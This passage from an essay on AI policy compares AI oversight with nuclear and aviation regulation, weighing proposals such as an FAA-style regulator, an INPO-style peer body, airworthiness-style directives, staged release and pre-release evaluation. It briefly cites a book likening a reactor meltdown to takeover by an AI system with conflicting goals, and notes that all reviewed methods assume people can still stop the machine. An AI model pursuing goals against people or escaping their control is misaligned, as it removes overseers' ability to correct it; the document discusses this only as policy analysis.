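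Critics of the comparison say that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, is hard to detect, is led by private companies, and changes too quickly. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid, and makes ambitious policies easier to discuss. This is a fair defense of the comparison in general, but copying a particular rule will work only if the relevant conditions are similar.

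War on the Rocks argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is misleading because the two are controlled differently. Armies keep nuclear weapons under guard, while AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. An American president answers to voters and can be impeached, but the head of an AI company has no mandate from voters.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel for handling catastrophic risk. It compares a reactor meltdown to a takeover by an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Amodei thinks aircraft, cars and drugs are the best comparison for now. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail. He says AI may later become more like weapons-grade nuclear material and need stricter rules.

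David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, opposes an FAA-style regulator for AI models. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), which sides with him, quotes him as saying that the FAA takes years to approve new products, that models would wait in a queue, and that China would win. He also expects the large companies to capture the regulator. His point about delay is strong, because many models would be out of date before a years-long review ended. But it does not apply to the FAA's power to act after a product's release, which the agency can use within days.

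In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor of public policy, proposes an AI version of INPO, the American nuclear industry's peer-review body, whose advisory board he sits on. He told KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that there are "no perfect mirrors", but that in both industries each company depends on the worst performer.

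Differences between the industries weaken Victor's proposal for an AI version of INPO. American utilities in 1979 mostly had separate territories and did not compete for customers, so they had little to lose by showing each other their methods. AI companies compete directly, and Victor concedes that few would lend their best staff. INPO also worked partly because the NRC could step in, and Victor suspects that the US government can no longer credibly threaten AI companies.

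Other critics think all of these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The evidence from reactor and aircraft fleets cannot settle whether they are right, because every method it covers depends on people still being able to stop the machine.

### Measures that carry over and measures that do not

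The airworthiness directive carries over best to AI models. A regulator that learns of a serious fault could order every company using a model to install a fix, restrict some uses or return to an earlier version by a deadline. Because the copies are identical, one order could cover all of them except those that have been downloaded. The regulator would need to distinguish serious faults from minor ones and specify what evidence would end the order.

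Spare margin also carries over to AI models, in the form of older models that developers keep ready and customers have tried. A duty to report incidents carries over as well, as long as it covers incidents during tests. Deliberate attacks on a model before release can partly serve the purpose of a fatigue test, especially if outsiders carry them out. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies with almost the same access as employees, which would also let them check the developer's repairs.

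In November 2026 he suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The F-35 shows the value of waiting, because the Pentagon bought many of the aircraft before tests revealed their weak bulkheads. A 60-day wait would have been more than long enough for the Fable 5 fault, which appeared in three days, but some faults take much longer to appear.

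Approving a design once and then producing it for years does not suit AI models, because developers change them too often and attackers find new methods after the approval. A long record of safe service is also weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft, because it helps little in predicting how the next version will behave, or how the same version will respond to an attack that nobody has tried yet.

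Staged release is useful against common faults, but a first month without problems is no evidence that a model is free of rare ones. Buying models from two companies does not give a customer an independent check on answers either. To check a dosage suggested by a model, a hospital would do better to ask a pharmacist or consult a table of safe doses.
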